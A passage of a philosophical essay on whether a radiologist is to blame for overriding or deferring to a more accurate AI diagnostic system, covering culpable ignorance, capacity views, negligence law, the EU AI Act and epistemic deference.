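Suppose Ana learned the system's accuracy figures in a training session. If a colleague asked, she would say without hesitation that the system reads these scans better than she does. But on a busy morning she overrides it without thinking about this. Her belief is dispositional, meaning that she would have the thought under the right conditions. It would be occurrent if she were consciously thinking it.

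Zimmerman argues that a person is culpable only if she has an occurrent belief that she is doing wrong, meaning one that is before her mind. He thinks the belief must play a part in her reasons for acting. If it isn't before her mind, she cannot intend to heed it or to ignore it, so she acts neither on it nor despite it, and it plays no part in her reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy once argued along related lines that we can reasonably expect of people only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from something she is unaware of.

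Rik Peels replies to Zimmerman that beliefs often shape what we do without coming to mind. Someone who decides to take a break in the park may consciously think only about the break, while also being moved by her beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends tend to be there. Haji gives the example of Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes that getting drunk is wrong but is not thinking about it at the time, and she still seems blameworthy. If only occurrent beliefs counted, people could escape blame just by not thinking about what they were doing. Levy later accepted that dispositional beliefs count too, and Zimmerman seems to make an exception for deliberate wrongdoing that has become habitual. A radiologist who habitually dismissed the system's recommendations might come under that exception.

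The dispositional view is more plausible here. Ana had the belief and could have recalled it the moment she looked at the recommendation, so a busy morning is not much of an excuse. She might have had a better excuse in an emergency that left her no time to recall it.

But some users who have heard the figures lack even a dispositional belief that the system is better. Ana might remember the system's accuracy from the training session and her own from her annual review without comparing them. Harman (2017), in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, discusses people who have sufficient evidence that something is true but don't realise that it is. She argues that this excuses them in some cases but not others, and that failing to realise a moral truth generally does not excuse. The truth Ana fails to realise is not a moral one, so her failure might excuse her. Some philosophers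 would still blame her, on the grounds that she could and should have made the comparison.

### Suspecting that the system is better

Many users will be somewhere between A and B. Ana may have heard that the new system is very good and asked for its record, but learned that nobody has compiled one for patients like hers. She suspects, but does not believe, that the system is the better judge. Guerrero (2007) argues in *Don't Know, Don't Kill* that such a state of mind can be enough for blame.

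He is arguing against the thesis that a person who acts from ignorance is culpable for the act only if she is culpable for the ignorance. In his counterexample, a man called Douglas wonders whether pigs have a moral status that would make it wrong to kill them for food. He cannot decide, and he kills and eats a pig because he likes the taste. Guerrero stipulates that pigs do have this status. The argument then goes as follows:

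1. Douglas acts from ignorance. He doesn't believe that pigs have this status, and he would have spared the pig if he had.
2. He is not to blame for his ignorance. The question is hard, and he made a reasonable effort to answer it.
3. He knows that he doesn't know, and he knows that killing the pig is wrong if it has this status.
4. He has other food that he would enjoy, and he doesn't believe that anything of substantial moral significance compels him to kill the pig.
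5. Anyone who kills a living thing under the conditions in 3 and 4 is blameworthy for it.
6. So Douglas is blameworthy for an act that he did from blameless ignorance.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Guerrero argues that several moral theories would support it, including forms of utilitarianism, contractualism and virtue ethics. He also asks us to imagine visitors from another planet who are unsure whether we have moral status. We would want them to hold back, and would think they ought to. In his view, a person who goes ahead despite such uncertainty is blameworthy even if the creature turns out to have no moral status, just as a driver who speeds through a stop light without looking is reckless even if the crossing is empty.

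Douglas is ignorant of a moral fact, but Guerrero says that his arguments also work, suitably modified, for ignorance of other facts. Ana also acts from ignorance, because she would have ordered the biopsy if she had believed that the system was better. Her ignorance isn't her fault, since she asked for the record and there was none. But she knows that she doesn't know how good the system is, and that not ordering the biopsy puts the patient in serious danger if the system deserves its reputation. If she sends the patient home because she wants to finish before lunch, Guerrero's reasoning implies that she is blameworthy. It would not imply this if the patient had a bleeding disorder that made a biopsy dangerous, because Ana would then have a weighty moral reason not to order one.

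Defenders of a strict awareness requirement can reply that if Ana thinks it is wrong to take this risk, she is an ordinary knowing wrongdoer. If she doesn't think so, she is ignorant of a moral truth about risk, and the strict requirement excuses her unless that ignorance is her own fault. This reply may save the requirement that she believe she is doing wrong, but not the requirement that she know the system is better, since in the first case she is blameworthy even though she only suspects that it is better.

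Philip Robichaud thinks an even weaker state of mind can be enough for blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a driver who thinks it would be good to check his brake lights before every trip, but not that he is obliged to. If the lights fail and someone dies, Robichaud thinks the driver can be blameworthy. By the same reasoning, Ana might be blameworthy if she merely thought it would be good to look again at the area the system had marked. Levy objects that when a person has good enough reasons either way, trivial features of the situation settle what she does, so it isn't reasonable to expect her to choose correctly. His objection is weaker against Guerrero, because a person who recognises a serious and avoidable risk to someone else usually has a decisive reason not to take it.

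### The worry that every user would be at fault

If suspicion is enough for blame, we seem to have grounds for blaming almost everyone who uses an uncertain tool. No radiologist knows for certain how good a system is on the scan in front of her. Ana would also be at fault whether she overrode the system or followed it, since either way she might have gone with the worse judge.

Guerrero considers a parallel principle, "Don't Know, Don't Drive". No driver knows that her trip will not injure anyone, so the principle implies that she is blameworthy unless she believes that she has a weighty moral reason to drive. Guerrero replies that we could apply the principle only to people who are less than, say, 80% confident that they will do no harm. We could also point out that some people have no real alternative to driving, because they would otherwise spend much of their lives walking. But if a driver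 is truly unsure whether she will cause a catastrophe and could have taken the bus, Guerrero accepts that she is blameworthy, since hating the bus would hardly excuse her to the victims.

A fixed threshold is the weakest of these replies. A driver who is 85% sure that she won't hit anyone should stay at home, whereas people can reasonably act on a 60% guess when little depends on it. Guerrero's own work suggests a better rule, that how sure a person must be before she acts depends on what will happen if she is wrong. In another of his examples, Jack and Jill each want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. Jack is counting the town's residents, and Jill is about to demolish the house. Knocking and shouting a few times is enough for Jack but not for Jill.

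The best reply to the worry extends this point to how much harm a person should expect, given her uncertainty. Suppose again that Ana's own estimate is 5%. She thinks it equally likely that the system is as good as the one in Mishra's example and that it is worthless and flags the same share of scans at random. Its recommendation should raise her estimate to about 21%, roughly halfway between 5% and 38%. If she gives the system only a 10% chance of being good, her estimate should rise to about 8%. A serious suspicion that the system is better changes what she ought to do much more than a faint one, and she isn't at fault for ignoring a faint one if a biopsy would on balance do more harm than good.

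Nor is Ana bound to be at fault whatever she does. Usually one option has the lower expected harm, and she can take it without blame even if it turns out badly. In C and D, that option may well be a biopsy. If Ana starts from an estimate of 50% and is as unsure about the system as before, its all-clear lowers her estimate only to about 31%. Guerrero's example of a president who must sign or veto a bill fits this reply. The president consults a wide range of experts, deliberates carefully and signs, but the bill does more harm than good for reasons nobody could have anticipated. Guerrero regards her as blameless, although she too acted under uncertainty.

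Guerrero does not base his principle on such calculations, because people rarely have precise probabilities. But Ana needs only a rough sense of how far she trusts the system, how bad a missed cancer would be and how much a biopsy would burden the patient.

Ana therefore doesn't need to know that the system is better than she is to be blameworthy. A true belief or a serious suspicion that it is better would be enough. She might even be blameworthy for ignoring a system that she rightly thinks is worse than she is, if its warning was still worth taking seriously. If direct blame requires awareness, it requires awareness of a serious risk to the patient that she could avoid without a comparable sacrifice.

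In variant B she has no idea of such a risk, so Guerrero's argument does not apply to her. He allows that people who are unaware of their own ignorance may be culpable only if that ignorance is their fault. A radiologist might instead avoid looking up the system's record so that nobody can blame her for overriding it. She has a reason to do this only if she suspects what the record shows, and that suspicion may already be enough to make her blameworthy.

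## When ignorance of the system's ability is no excuse

It is easy to blame a radiologist who avoids looking at the system's track record because she suspects what it shows. Thomas Aquinas called this affected ignorance, which a person chooses in order to have an excuse. FitzPatrick (2008) explains in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* that such a person usually knows she is neglecting a duty to find out, so even philosophers who set very strict conditions on blame can hold her responsible.

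Ana is harder to blame in variant B because she suspects nothing. Suppose that a month before the scan the hospital had emailed its radiologists a short report showing that the system outperformed them on scans like this one, and that she never opened it. Most people would say she should have known, but an influential argument implies that she is probably not to blame.

### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have both defended versions of this argument. It relies on Holly Smith's notion of a benighting act, which is an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant that something she does later is wrong. Leaving the report unopened would be one. Applied to Ana, the argument goes as follows:

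1. Ana did not know that she was exposing her patient to a serious and avoidable risk. She is to blame for doing so only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. People cannot decide at will what to believe. So Ana is to blame for not knowing only if she is to blame for an earlier benighting act.
3. Blame for a benighting act has the same conditions as blame for any other act. She is directly to blame for leaving the report unopened only if she was aware that this was wrong and that it would probably keep her ignorant.
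4. If she was not aware of that, she was acting from ignorance then too, and the argument starts again from step 1.
5. The regress stops only at something she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, she ought not to do it. Philosophers call such an act akratic.
6. So Ana is blameworthy for the harm only if overriding the system was akratic or resulted from an earlier akratic act.

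In Rosen's own example, also medical, a surgeon orders type B blood for a type A patient without double-checking the chart, which standard practice requires. Rudy applies the argument to this case in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*. If it never crossed the surgeon's mind to check, she failed to check unwittingly, so we have to look for an earlier wrong that she did knowingly. Perhaps she knew that she was forgetful and ought to ask a colleague to remind her, but decided not to. If we find no such wrong, the argument excuses her for harming the patient. Rudy thinks most of us would give little weight to her plea that she never thought about the chart.

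By this standard, few users who never looked at the validation data would be to blame. Some didn't notice the email, others took it for marketing, and others decided their patients needed the time more. Even a radiologist who thinks "I really ought to read this" may persuade herself that tomorrow will do. She is to blame only if she judges that she should read it now, foresees that she will otherwise stay ignorant of something important, and still doesn't read it. Zimmerman calls the view "pretty radical", Philosophy News reports.

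Rosen goes further and argues that we can never be confident that an act was akratic. Someone who seems to act against her own judgment may have briefly changed her mind or failed to bring that judgment to mind. He concludes that we should suspend judgment about blame in every case. FitzPatrick thinks this is the weakest part of the argument. People often know that they are procrastinating while they do it, and guilt felt at the time is good evidence, though not proof, that they are acting against their own judgment. A radiologist who winces whenever she scrolls past the report is probably doing so. This reply applies to only a few cases, however, since most people with unread reports feel no guilt about them.

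The argument is only about blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, distinguishes whether someone is to blame from whether the act was wrong, so a sceptic about blame can still agree that doctors ought to read validation reports.

Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere. According to one reply, people are to blame when epistemic vices, such as arrogance, keep them ignorant. According to another, it is enough that they could and should have known. The table gives each view's verdict on four versions of variant B, assuming Ana has no further excuse.

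| Why Ana never read a report | Regress argument | Epistemic vice | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knew she ought to read it and chose not to | To blame | To blame | To blame |
| She assumed that no machine could teach her anything | Not to blame | To blame | To blame |
| She meant to read it and forgot | Not to blame | Not to blame | To blame |
| Nobody sent one, and she had no reason to ask | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |

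### Arrogance and other epistemic vices

FitzPatrick rejects the third step. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sincerely believes that his practices are acceptable. FitzPatrick asks what we could reasonably have expected Potter to do to avoid or correct his ignorance. Potter had a good education and lived among people who challenged his views, but he dismissed their objections out of arrogance and complacency. He understood why it matters to test an opinion, since he would never have relied on a single firm with a vested interest for his market forecasts, but he didn't apply this to his moral opinions. FitzPatrick concludes that Potter's ignorance is culpable even if he never knew that he was neglecting a duty.

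Ana could easily resemble Potter. Suppose she reads the trials before using a new contrast agent and thinks poorly of colleagues who don't, but ignores the report because she is sure that no machine can read a scan as well as she can. She would then be failing to meet a standard she already accepts. If the last three systems the hospital bought had been useless, her dismissal would look more like a reasonable but mistaken inference, and FitzPatrick would have less reason to blame her.

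Neil Levy thinks we can expect of people only what they could reason their way to. He objects that an arrogant person doesn't think she is arrogant. She believes the challenges to her opinion are worthless, so she has no reason of her own to examine them.

The objection has some force against blaming Potter, whose whole moral outlook would have to change. It has less force against blaming Ana, because her own outlook gives her a reason to read the report. She believes that doctors should look at the evidence on new tools, and the system is one. Levy could answer that Ana doesn't see the connection. But if failing to apply one's own principles were always an excuse, it would excuse nearly all hypocrites who don't notice their hypocrisy.

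James Montmarquet also rejects the second step, because he thinks people can be directly to blame for their beliefs. He argues that people directly control how carefully they form a belief and so directly control the belief, just as someone who can whistle carefully controls both the care and the whistling. Zimmerman replies that whistling is an action, whereas a belief is a state that may result from an action. Suppose Ana saw the system make one silly mistake and decided on the spot that it was no good. Montmarquet could blame her for the belief itself, while Zimmerman would ask whether she knew at that moment that she was being careless. Zimmerman seems right about whistling, but this does not save step 3, because Ana could have taken more care, whether we blame her for the belief or for the carelessness that produced it.

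### Being able to know

Some failures involve neither vice nor an earlier breach of duty. In George Sher's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. This usually takes a few minutes, but this time a dispute at the school keeps her for hours. She forgets the dog and returns to find it unconscious. Alessandra loves the dog and could not have predicted the dispute, yet many people think she is to blame.

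Sher, Randolph Clarke and Rudy use such cases to defend capacity views. On these views, a person can be directly blameworthy for something she does unwittingly if she should have known better and could have, given her evidence, opportunities and mental capacities. Ana can therefore be blameworthy on these views if she meant to read the report and forgot.

They can also blame her in some cases where there was no report. Imagine that over six months a colleague ordered biopsies for a dozen patients whom the system had flagged and Ana had cleared. Most of them had cancer, and Ana saw the results, but she never drew the obvious conclusion that the system could find cancers she missed. Because she already had the evidence, she violated a norm of awareness, which requires a person to notice or remember something, rather than a duty of inquiry, which requires a person to go and find something out.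 If all the evidence of the system's ability had been in a file she had never heard of, she could not have noticed it, and we would need to know whether she had a duty to look for it.

The usual objection to capacity views is that noticing and remembering happen to us rather than being things we do, so it is unfair to blame people for failing at them. Sher accepts that Alessandra did not control her lapse. He thinks she is still to blame because the lapse came from traits that make her who she is, which may even be good traits, such as her concern for her children. Levy replies that we learn nothing about someone's regard for others by tracing her lapse to her psychology.

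Rudy keeps the control condition but defines control differently. He argues that Zimmerman and Rosen place ignorance beyond our direct control only because they limit such control to what people do intentionally and with full awareness. If control means having the relevant capacities, Ana had direct control over whether she noticed the pattern. Rudy concedes that he has no conclusive argument for his definition, but says it preserves many of our ordinary judgments about blame.

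It is also hard to say when a person *could* have noticed something. If Ana would spot such a pattern nine times out of ten, she clearly has the capacity, but if she would spot it only once in ten times, it seems harsh to insist that she could have. Clarke and Rudy suggest looking at how she has done in similar situations before, but she may have lost the capacity since then, or may have a good one that she rarely uses because she doesn't care.

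Still, capacity views are more believable than the regress argument in the case of Rosen's surgeon. If a surgeon can easily remember to check a chart, and her patient depends on her doing so, forgetting doesn't excuse her. But a lapse reveals less about a person than arrogance does, so it seems fair to blame Ana less if she forgot than if she was contemptuous.

### What we can fairly expect a user to find out

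Both replies depend on what it is reasonable to expect of Ana. Mishra discusses this for a system that diagnoses childhood diseases from health records about as accurately as experienced paediatricians. He thinks a doctor who uses such a system has six questions to answer:

1. What does the system recommend?
2. How does it explain the recommendation?
3. How accurate is it in this particular case?
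4. How should the explanation affect her view of the system?
5. How does the system compare with her?
6. How much weight should she give its recommendation?

The system answers the first two. Mishra argues that the doctor cannot reach a decision without taking some position on the other four, even if she never thinks about them. So in variant B, Ana not only lacks the belief that the system is better but also, by going with her own reading, acts on the unexamined assumption that the recommendation deserves little or no weight.

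Such assumptions can be wrong if a doctor relies on the system's average accuracy for a patient outside its intended range, such as an adult in the case of the paediatric system. She may also misjudge her own ability. The paediatric system outperformed junior doctors but not senior ones, so a junior doctor who thinks she is as good as the senior ones will wrongly conclude that the system does not outperform her.

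Mistakes like these excuse a doctor unless she is to blame for making them. Mishra favours asking whether a person with her training could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if she did not. If someone had taught Ana that she would be making these judgments and how to make them well, and she still got them wrong, we could blame her without having to find an earlier act that went against her own better judgment. Rosen would object that this ends the regress by assuming that blame does not require awareness. The best defence is FitzPatrick's argument that we care about awareness because it is unfair to blame people for what they could not reasonably have avoided. Sometimes they could reasonably have avoided their ignorance without being aware of any duty to do so.

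Blame for not knowing something also depends on how hard it is to learn. Mishra draws on philosophers who think difficulty reduces blame when it comes from a lack of skill, but perhaps not when the task merely takes effort. Ana can read a two-page report with some effort, but she would need skill to work out how often the system is right when she confidently disagrees with it about dense tissue. We can expect her to know what the system is for, whether anyone has tested it against radiologists on similar patients, and roughly how it did. Mishra does not require doctors to work out the rest themselves, but he thinks the answers should be accessible to them.

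Even if Ana ought to have known something, she may not be to blame for not knowing it. FitzPatrick mentions a doctor who should have known about a side effect described in a journal supplement, but whose nurse had accidentally thrown the supplement away. Similarly, a spam filter could keep Ana's report from reaching her.

Mishra also raises a puzzle in which a physician and an equally able system disagree about a patient. The physician assumes that one should stand by one's own view when an equal disagrees, and his treatment harms the patient. He seems culpable, because he formed this assumption hastily and without considering any arguments. Similarly, a bystander who thumps a coughing stranger on the back and makes him worse can't defend himself by saying that some doctors would have done the same, because they would have had medical reasons and he had none. But some philosophers who have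 studied disagreement also think that we should stand by our own views, partly because this fits our intuitions about trusting ourselves, and the physician may have had the same intuition. Mishra leaves open whether he is still culpable because he skipped the rest of the experts' reasoning, whether he was never really ignorant, or whether we should reject or refine the demand for expert reasoning.

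Whether the physician's haste made a difference to the patient depends on whether more thought would have changed his mind. If he would have held the same view after a month of reading, it is hard to blame him for the harm on the grounds that he was hasty. The puzzle is less troubling for variant B. Mishra chose a system of comparable accuracy partly because deferring to a far better one seems more obviously right, and Ana would probably have lost confidence in her own reading if she had looked at the report.

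### When the hospital never trained her

Suppose instead that the hospital switched the system on without any report or training. Then the managers, not Ana, committed the benighting act. If they knew that the radiologists wouldn't realise the system was more capable than they were, and that patients might suffer, we can blame the managers even if we accept the regress argument.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* argues that clinicians should learn to use AI, like any other new tool, before they use it on patients. Health Education England, a public body, has developed a basic framework for such training. But medical curricula are already crowded, and no course can teach a doctor which of an opaque system's outputs are wrong. The article therefore warns against treating the clinician as a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped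 to cause. Developers can foresee that busy doctors will sometimes accept bad recommendations, so they keep some responsibility even if they warn users.

The article illustrates this with an experimental system that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals had treated them aggressively, so the system rated them as low-risk. No hospital used it, but if a doctor had sent such a patient home on its advice, both the doctor and the developer would be to blame, according to the article. A doctor should know that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma. Ana's ignorance is easier to excuse, because her medical training did not teach her how well a particular product performs.

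This excuse weakens with time. An untrained user generally knows she is untrained, and after a year of daily use we could fairly expect Ana to have asked how good the system was. But asking would not have helped if nobody had compiled a record. *Evaluating the epistemic condition of responsibility for AI*, a master's thesis, argues that individual users often fail the epistemic condition and proposes collective duties to produce the missing knowledge. In a radiology department, each reader could log her verdicts, and the hospital could compare them with the system's and with later diagnoses.

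### The law's "should have known"

A court hearing a negligence claim asks whether the doctor fell below the standard of care, not whether she acted akratically. As Mishra explains, this means asking whether a professional using reasonable skill and care could have made the same error. Under the Bolam test, the classic English version from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors in her field accepts as proper. Since the *Bolitho* decision of 1997, courts can reject a practice that does not stand up to logical analysis. Because the defence depends on what her colleagues do rather than on what she knew, Ana may have one even though she never opened the report, if responsible radiologists still go by their own readings when a system disagrees.

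She might lose that protection as systems improve. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that once machines are clearly better at diagnosis, malpractice law may come to treat their use as the standard of care. A doctor who ignored such a machine could then be negligent whether or not she knew how good it was. Froomkin and colleagues worry that hospitals might stop employing the doctors who could catch a machine's mistakes, and they propose changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved. What the law required of doctors would depend largely on the evidence before the court. The trial by Gommers and colleagues tested AI-supported screening, so it would support a duty to consult a system more readily than a duty to obey one.

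The EU's AI Act places its duties mainly on organisations. As adopted in 2024, it required those that use AI to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy, starting in February 2025. It also requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Such duties affect Ana's moral position indirectly, since she has fewer excuses if her hospital trains her properly.

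A person can be legally negligent without being morally blameworthy, or the reverse. English law holds a trainee to the standard of the post she fills, even if she could not yet have met it, whereas on a capacity view her inability may excuse her. If a whole profession ignored validation data out of complacency, the Bolam test might protect its members, but they would have no excuse on FitzPatrick's account. Mishra accepts that courts need cruder tests than philosophers do. He treats the law's use of foreseeability as modest support for his own view, but allows that the law may be ethically short-sighted.

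Even when Ana is at fault, her ignorance can also affect moral blame without affecting damages. Damages compensate the patient for her injury, which is the same in variants A and B. Rudy finds it plausible that even culpable ignorance excuses to some degree, because it is worse to do wrong knowingly. If so, Ana is less blameworthy for overriding a system whose record she carelessly failed to read than for overriding one she knew was better.

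## Whether relying on a better judge excuses

In variant C, Ana suspects cancer, the system recommends against a biopsy, and she follows it because she knows that it is right more often than she is. She could offer a justification by arguing that following the system was the right decision given what she had to go on, even though it turned out badly. Or she could offer an excuse by admitting that following it was wrong but denying that she is to blame, perhaps because she had no real chance to do better. If Ana was justified, she and her colleagues should do the same for the next patient, but if she only had an excuse, someone should change something before then.

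### Depending on people who know more

The argument that deferring to a better judge can be justified is older than modern AI. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) points out that he believes countless things without having the evidence for them. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, for example, because other people have done the research. He proposes that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's authority when she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe it. She may not know what the expert's reasons are, and might not understand them if she did.

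Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she recognises as an expert, unless the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Otherwise, he thinks it can be irrational for her to think for herself. She can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are good, so she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

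If this applied to Ana, refusing to follow the system would have been irrational. But Ana, unlike a layperson, is trained to read scans and is right about most of them. Also, an expert can listen to a layperson's objection and explain what is wrong with it. The system does not respond to Ana's doubts, so she has to judge for herself whether they are sound.

Hardwig also claims that B's reasons for trusting A are not evidence for what A believes. He argues that the case for a claim is no stronger after B finds out that A has evidence for it than it was before. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this, and the rejection seems right in Ana's case. When a system with a good record clears a patient, Ana should think cancer less likely, and anything that should change her estimate is evidence in the ordinary sense. Ana has to decide using the evidence she has, even if an expert's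 opinion adds nothing to the evidence that everyone has between them.

### Epistemic enslavement

In 1998, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven used Hardwig's idea to defend something closer to an excuse. He argued that people who work with computer systems may not be responsible for the disasters they help to cause. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, reconstructs his argument and then criticises it. The argument begins with a kind of workplace that van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche, which meets four conditions:

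- Inscrutability. The user cannot monitor what the system is doing, because she has no access to it or because there is too much to follow.
- Pressure. She has to make a decision, has very little time, and cannot get expert help from outside.
- Error. The system may contain bugs or a faulty model of the world, or may behave unpredictably when people connect it to other systems. Testing cannot rule out every mistake.
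- Opacity. Because of the other three conditions, she cannot question the system in the way that people normally question experts to find out whether they are reliable.

A user is epistemically dependent on a system when she has good reason to believe what it tells her but cannot check it herself. If she also works in an epistemic niche that includes the system, van den Hoven calls her epistemically enslaved to it. He then argues as follows:

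1. An enslaved user does not know the grounds for the claims she accepts, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
2. Without intellectual autonomy, she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others.
3. Being able to do these things is part of being a morally autonomous person.
4. So she is not morally responsible for a disaster that results from her use of the system.

Van den Hoven raises the same worry in an abstract in *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*. Computers can improve people's reasoning, which he calls epistemic empowerment, but users may depend on them so heavily that they can no longer think for themselves about what is right and account to others for what they do.

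Ana meets most of the conditions for being enslaved, but perhaps not the pressure condition. If her patient can wait a day for a colleague to look at the scan, Ana depends on the system without being enslaved to it. A radiologist alone at night with a stroke patient would be a better example.

Rooksby replies that the argument would relieve far too many people of responsibility. She thinks that enslavement amounts to ordinary dependence on experts plus time pressure, so we could be enslaved to our mechanics, our power tools and even our glasses. Experts also often depend on each other. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. It would be odd to say that they were not responsible for what they published.

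A common excuse can still be a good one. If a driver hits a cyclist because a mechanic failed to fix her brakes, we normally excuse her, since she had good reason to think they were safe. Trusting the mechanic didn't stop her from being a moral agent, and we would still blame her if she had been speeding.

### Accepting a claim without believing it

Rooksby also denies that enslaved users lose their intellectual autonomy. Van den Hoven assumes that people cannot choose what to believe and that training leads users to regard the system's picture of the world as accurate, and he concludes that they have no choice but to believe its output. Rooksby answers that even if we can't believe things at will, nothing forces us to believe every instrument we normally trust, such as a petrol gauge.

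She uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between belief and acceptance. To believe a claim is to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to decide to use it as a premise in one's reasoning, whether or not it feels true. In her example, a worker in an airport control tower sees a plane heading for a runway, but the computer system indicates that the runway is clear. The worker believes that it is not clear, but she may accept that it is and act accordingly, because the system is generally far more reliable than she is. If this leads to a disaster, she can argue that deferring to the system was justified because it was rational, but she cannot use van den Hoven's excuse that she had to defer.

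Ana is in a similar position in variant C. She believes the patient may well have cancer, but accepts that a biopsy is unnecessary and sends the patient home. Accepting something is a decision, so we can ask whether Ana decided well.

The control-tower worker probably did not. She can infer little from the system's general reliability about how often it is right when she can plainly see a plane, and keeping a runway closed for a few minutes is much better than risking a collision. Rooksby leaves open the further question of when people should trust their own judgment.

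Even people who cannot avoid believing a system often have a choice about what to do with the information. French police officers once shot and killed a driver after inaccurate computer information led them to believe the car was stolen. Rooksby argues that even if the officers were not responsible for that belief, they were answerable for the shooting, assuming they could have done something less deadly. She relies on Ronald Milo's view that ignorance excuses a person only if she could not have avoided the act, given her ignorance, and could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. Rooksby treats whether the officers were also to blame as a further question.

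Taken literally, Milo's account would excuse hardly anyone. A nurse who injects a mislabelled drug, for example, could have avoided it by injecting nothing. A better test is whether the act would have been reasonable if the person's mistaken belief had been true. The nurse passes this test, but the officers do not, because a car being stolen is no reason to kill its driver.

Ana also had more than two options. She could have accepted that the patient probably did not have cancer and still asked her to come back for another scan in three months. Rooksby allows that users may have no real choice when a system gives them orders, but Ana received only a recommendation.

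### Responsibility for working conditions

Van den Hoven did not want enslavement to be a complete excuse. He started from the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that a person with a task must see to it that the task gets done and that doing it harms nobody. Van den Hoven added a meta-task responsibility to see to it that conditions make both possible. Through this form of tracing, a user who could not have detected an error might still be answerable for working in conditions where she could not detect it.

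Rooksby accepts part of this proposal. A person should make sure that she is capable of her task, so Ana should know how to use the system and should not read scans when she is exhausted. Rooksby calls such responsibilities internal. External responsibilities concern other people and equipment, and Rooksby argues that in an organisation they belong to the group, which can assign them to particular members. If the hospital has asked someone to test the system, the radiologists do not each need to test it again.

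Rooksby sees two problems with giving every user external responsibilities. It would demand too much of them, because even a system's designers cannot guarantee that it is free of errors, and a user who hired an expert to check it could not assess the expert's work. Junior staff might also be in the awkward position of having to check whether their superiors were deceiving them, because information systems contain what people have entered as well as what the computer has generated.

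Instead, Rooksby recommends that employers give staff the training and time they need for any supervision they do, and consider ways to report problems, such as an anonymous complaints centre. Few people work under extreme pressure all day, so users can think about the system in quieter hours and report anything odd. Suppose Ana had noticed over several months that the system tended to clear a type of shadow she found worrying. If she said nothing and the same thing happened in variant C, some of the blame would trace back to her silence. If she reported it and the hospital ignored her, the hospital would deserve more of the blame. But noticing the pattern would also have given her less reason to trust the system on that scan.

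In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, the philosopher Babushkina is less forgiving. She argues that relying on AI is nothing like being forced at gunpoint, because the user remains free and can get relevant information. Unless someone deceives or forces the user, she may be to blame if relying on AI leaves her unable to judge well. In the paper's main example, someone has to decide whether to adopt an animal she cannot see. Her only information is a percentage from a program that tells dogs from wolves and has a high reported success rate. She does not know that every wolf in its training pictures was standing in snow, and that the program therefore relies on snow and is unreliable on other pictures.

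This example seems to support Rooksby's point about demanding too much. An ordinary user could ask whether anyone had tested the program on different pictures, but she could hardly find out about the snow herself.

Van den Hoven returned to epistemic niches in 2025 with Giorgia Pozzi and Stefan Buijsman, in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. They consider dependence harmful when it brings the obligation to comply that made variant A look so bad for Ana. This view of the user differs from van den Hoven's in 1998. Only a moral agent can have an obligation, and someone who does what she is obliged to do is justified and doesn't need an excuse. They propose designing the niche better as a remedy.

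The obligation holds only if the clinician could not justify the risk of refusing. But in variant C, refusing would mean ordering a biopsy. The main risk would be that the biopsy was unnecessary, and Ana could justify that risk by pointing to what she saw on the scan. So she may not be obliged to comply, even though she cannot assess the system's output in this variant either.

### Replacing one's own reasons

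Even if Ana had no obligation to follow the system, following it may have been reasonable. Leaving aside any earlier promise or hospital rule, that depends on how she should have combined its recommendation with her own reading. Preemption is the view that a recognised authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, not be added to them.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* attributes the main argument for preemption to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. If an authority is right more often than you are, your best chance of being right is to adopt its verdicts, and giving weight to your own opinion will only make you less accurate. In the earlier example, the system is right on 90% of scans and Ana on 80%. If she overrode it in a random half of their disagreements, she would be right on only 85%.

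But Ana would not choose at random. In the earlier example, she followed the system only when she was unsure of her own reading, and she was right on 92% of scans, which was better than the system. The argument for preemption therefore depends on how well people can tell when to trust themselves. They may not be very good at it. The dermatology physicians Chanda and colleagues tested would have scored higher if they had copied every answer the system gave.

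Preemption applies only to an authority that Ana has good reason to consider reliable, so it does not require her to obey the system blindly. She could disregard the recommendation if she learned that the system had been malfunctioning that morning, just as Hardwig's layperson can disregard an expert who is lying, but not merely because the scan looked suspicious to her. On this view, following the system was the justified default in variant C, and Ana doesn't need an excuse. We could even have criticised her if she had overridden it, although doing so would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

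### Adding the verdict to one's own reasons

Jennifer Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, according to which an authority's verdict is strong evidence that we should weigh with everything else we know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* favours a version of this view on the grounds that three familiar objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is an AI system:

- An authority may not have considered everything that the user knows. Because AI systems are so often right, users may assume that the system has already taken their reasons into account.
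- People who have learned to trust a bad authority may find it hard to stop. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which can serve as a warning, but AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.
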